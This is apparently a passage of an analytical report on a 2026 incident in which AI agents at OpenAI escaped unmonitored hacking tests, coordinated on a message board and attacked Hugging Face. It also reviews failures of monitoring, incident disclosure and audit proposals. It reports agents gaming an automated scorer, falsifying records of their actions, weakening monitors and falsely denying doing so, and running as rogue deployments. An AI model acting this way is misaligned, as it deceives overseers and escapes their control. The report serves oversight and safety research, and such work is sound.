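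After the incident, OpenAI found in its old records that this kind of probing and cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. The records existed before July, but OpenAI seems not to have measured the trend until afterwards. A company could measure such behaviour during training by inspecting a random sample of rewarded attempts. If 1 percent of attempts involved cheating, inspectors who could recognise it would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case in a sample of 300.

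A simpler sign to spot was that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks before the test and given agents an acceptable way to give up.

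Anthropic's break-ins offer some support for this indicator. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies mostly blamed small operational errors and tasks that were too hard or impossible. But investigators looked for impossible tasks only after something had gone wrong, and nobody has reported how many tests contain such tasks without causing trouble.

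### What was knowable on 7 July

The table separates the facts that OpenAI had, or could easily have collected, when it resumed testing from those that emerged later.

| Indicator | Knowable by 7 July | Clear only in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Whether safeguards cover internal tests | The monitors did not run on the hacking tests | The agents would be active on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them |
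| Whether alerts reach people with authority | Two groups had seen the message board, and the leaders handling the outage had not heard of it | The messages were a more serious sign than the network activity that set off the alert |
| Whether a near miss stops work | OpenAI was restarting three days after an outage without knowing why the agents had caused it | The agents would find another way out within a day |
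| Whether training rewards unwanted behaviour | No model had ever solved 198 of the tasks | Cheating had increased during training, and agents would attack another company because of the test |

OpenAI could have acted on the information in the middle column without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. It only had to notice that agents with unusual hacking ability were running unmonitored, days after a serious break-in that nobody had fully explained.

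These indicators come from a single incident. If AI companies that have had no serious incident share the same four weaknesses, the indicators are good reasons to improve safeguards everywhere but do not show which company is likely to fail next.

### How much experts foresaw

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission, but could not have made one hard to shut down. The report appeared in May, about a week before OpenAI's team first saw the message board. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report also documented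 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments and some by hiding what they had done.

METR was right about the kind of event, and more accurate than most of the experts who assessed organisations before other disasters. But its judgement covered four companies and gave no date. Its evidence was also from February and March, so it could not describe the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI did not start training until May or June.

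Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, has described five things she initially got wrong about the incident. She assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but METR found that about 1,200 had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. She thought reports of agents "leaving notes" were a misunderstanding until she saw more than 70,000 messages and files. She thought the agents were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already worked out how to generate answers and were mostly trying to learn how to fool the automated scorer. She also did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying the records of what they had done.

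Cotra's surprise suggests that an expert can get the general danger right and still badly underestimate its scale. Someone who had listed "an agent escapes from a test" as a risk in June would probably have planned for only one agent. Cotra already knew that the incident had happened, however, so her surprise does not measure how well she would have forecast it.

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks a takeover would begin with agents taking over the AI company, and expects that agents will probably be able to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside a company by about the end of February 2027. A less alarming reading is that the agents were trying very hard to pass a test, and hiding evidence happened to help. Under either reading, a company should watch for agents that hide evidence,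 because an agent that does so to fool a scorer can also mislead human reviewers.

### Monitoring that looked better from outside

The July incident raised the question of whether other companies' monitoring was any better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument rests partly on the models' limited ability to act covertly and partly on safeguards that would probably catch them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis for security specialists, points out that Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

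In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

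This directly compares what insiders and outsiders can see, and outsiders had the more flattering view. One lightweight review of one company can't show how large the gap usually is. But companies choose what to withhold, and have more reason to withhold an embarrassing example than a reassuring one. Readers of any company's public report should probably assume the monitoring is somewhat worse than it looks.

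Anthropic did publish some unflattering facts, including an eleven-month gap, unnoticed by its own staff, in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It also disclosed a case of agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the company's process failures. Internal indicators such as the filter gap give no warning unless someone checks for them.

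OpenAI's disclosures in October showed another way monitoring can fail. *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two incidents in which coding agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of agents. One agent then falsely denied removing a monitor. OpenAI did not class these among its most severe incidents (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). It suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

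Two days later METR announced that it had found several new vulnerabilities in a trial attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The vulnerabilities were of low severity, but they matter more than that suggests because OpenAI had made monitoring central to its response to the July incident. A company should count every change made to a monitor without human approval, and its agents should not have permission to make such changes.

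### What the July investigators could not examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the July incident. Three researchers spent six days at its offices. OpenAI let them study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of their data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the incident's causes in training, how well safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. The public account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI. No one independent of OpenAI has established whom the team told in late May, or why the on-call staff let the test continue.

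The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the activity, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that the agents made mistakes that took time to catch, and that it could not rule out that they were deliberately deceptive. About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions that the original agents had falsified, though all the examples METR found were small tests.

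OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's final report, and it redacted some context about how the main model was trained and used. But it also shared the agents' unedited reasoning, let METR speak to nine of its researchers, and twice invited METR back when the data proved inadequate. The visit was originally planned for two days, and METR revised its report substantially after each return, which suggests that a two-day investigation would have got important things wrong.

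### Recording near misses

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, including those that do no harm. In September, OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally.

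Companies can still leave incidents out of their disclosures. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding forum. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI knew about the edits for weeks and chose not to disclose them because they resembled cases it had already shared. That is a poor reason, because repetition distinguishes a trend from a one-off. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that America's new transparency laws would not cover such events and should be expanded.

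A mandatory public log might discourage staff from recording minor cases, because any entry could end up in the news. A company could instead record every case in an internal log that nobody can edit later, let outside reviewers read all of it, and publish only the serious cases and the totals.

### Finding the causes

METR proposes that independent researchers lead or at least closely review investigations of the worst incidents. They would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fix addresses the cause. This would require running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

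METR accepts that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The work would still be worthwhile if the next model is trained in a similar way, as it usually is. A short early inquiry could establish the basic facts while the longer one continues. Companies will also worry about trade secrets, because a detailed account of how a model learned to cheat would reveal part of how they trained it.

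### Auditing the whole company

Six months before the July incident, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed regular audits, which, unlike an investigation, would not wait for something to go wrong. Auditors would have secure access to confidential information and would examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would have covered the unmonitored tests and the handling of alerts.

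The proposal defines four levels of assurance. Auditors at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, rely heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and say the top two are not yet feasible.

They recognise that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and that a finding may be out of date within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger a new review. But the incident trigger depends on someone recognising an incident as serious, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise the July outage as a warning about agent behaviour. Auditors would need to read the alerts themselves instead of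 waiting to be called in.

The hardest problem is keeping outside evaluators independent. In September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. SE Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges the ties, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, but these rules would not give an auditor any power over a company that stops cooperating.

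An outside assessor with deep access may also be unable to publish its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

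Bank examiners can force a bank to change. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. If the law also guaranteed auditors access for a fixed term, a company could not end an audit because it disliked the findings. A regulator with the power to halt testing could then read the evidence that the public version omits.
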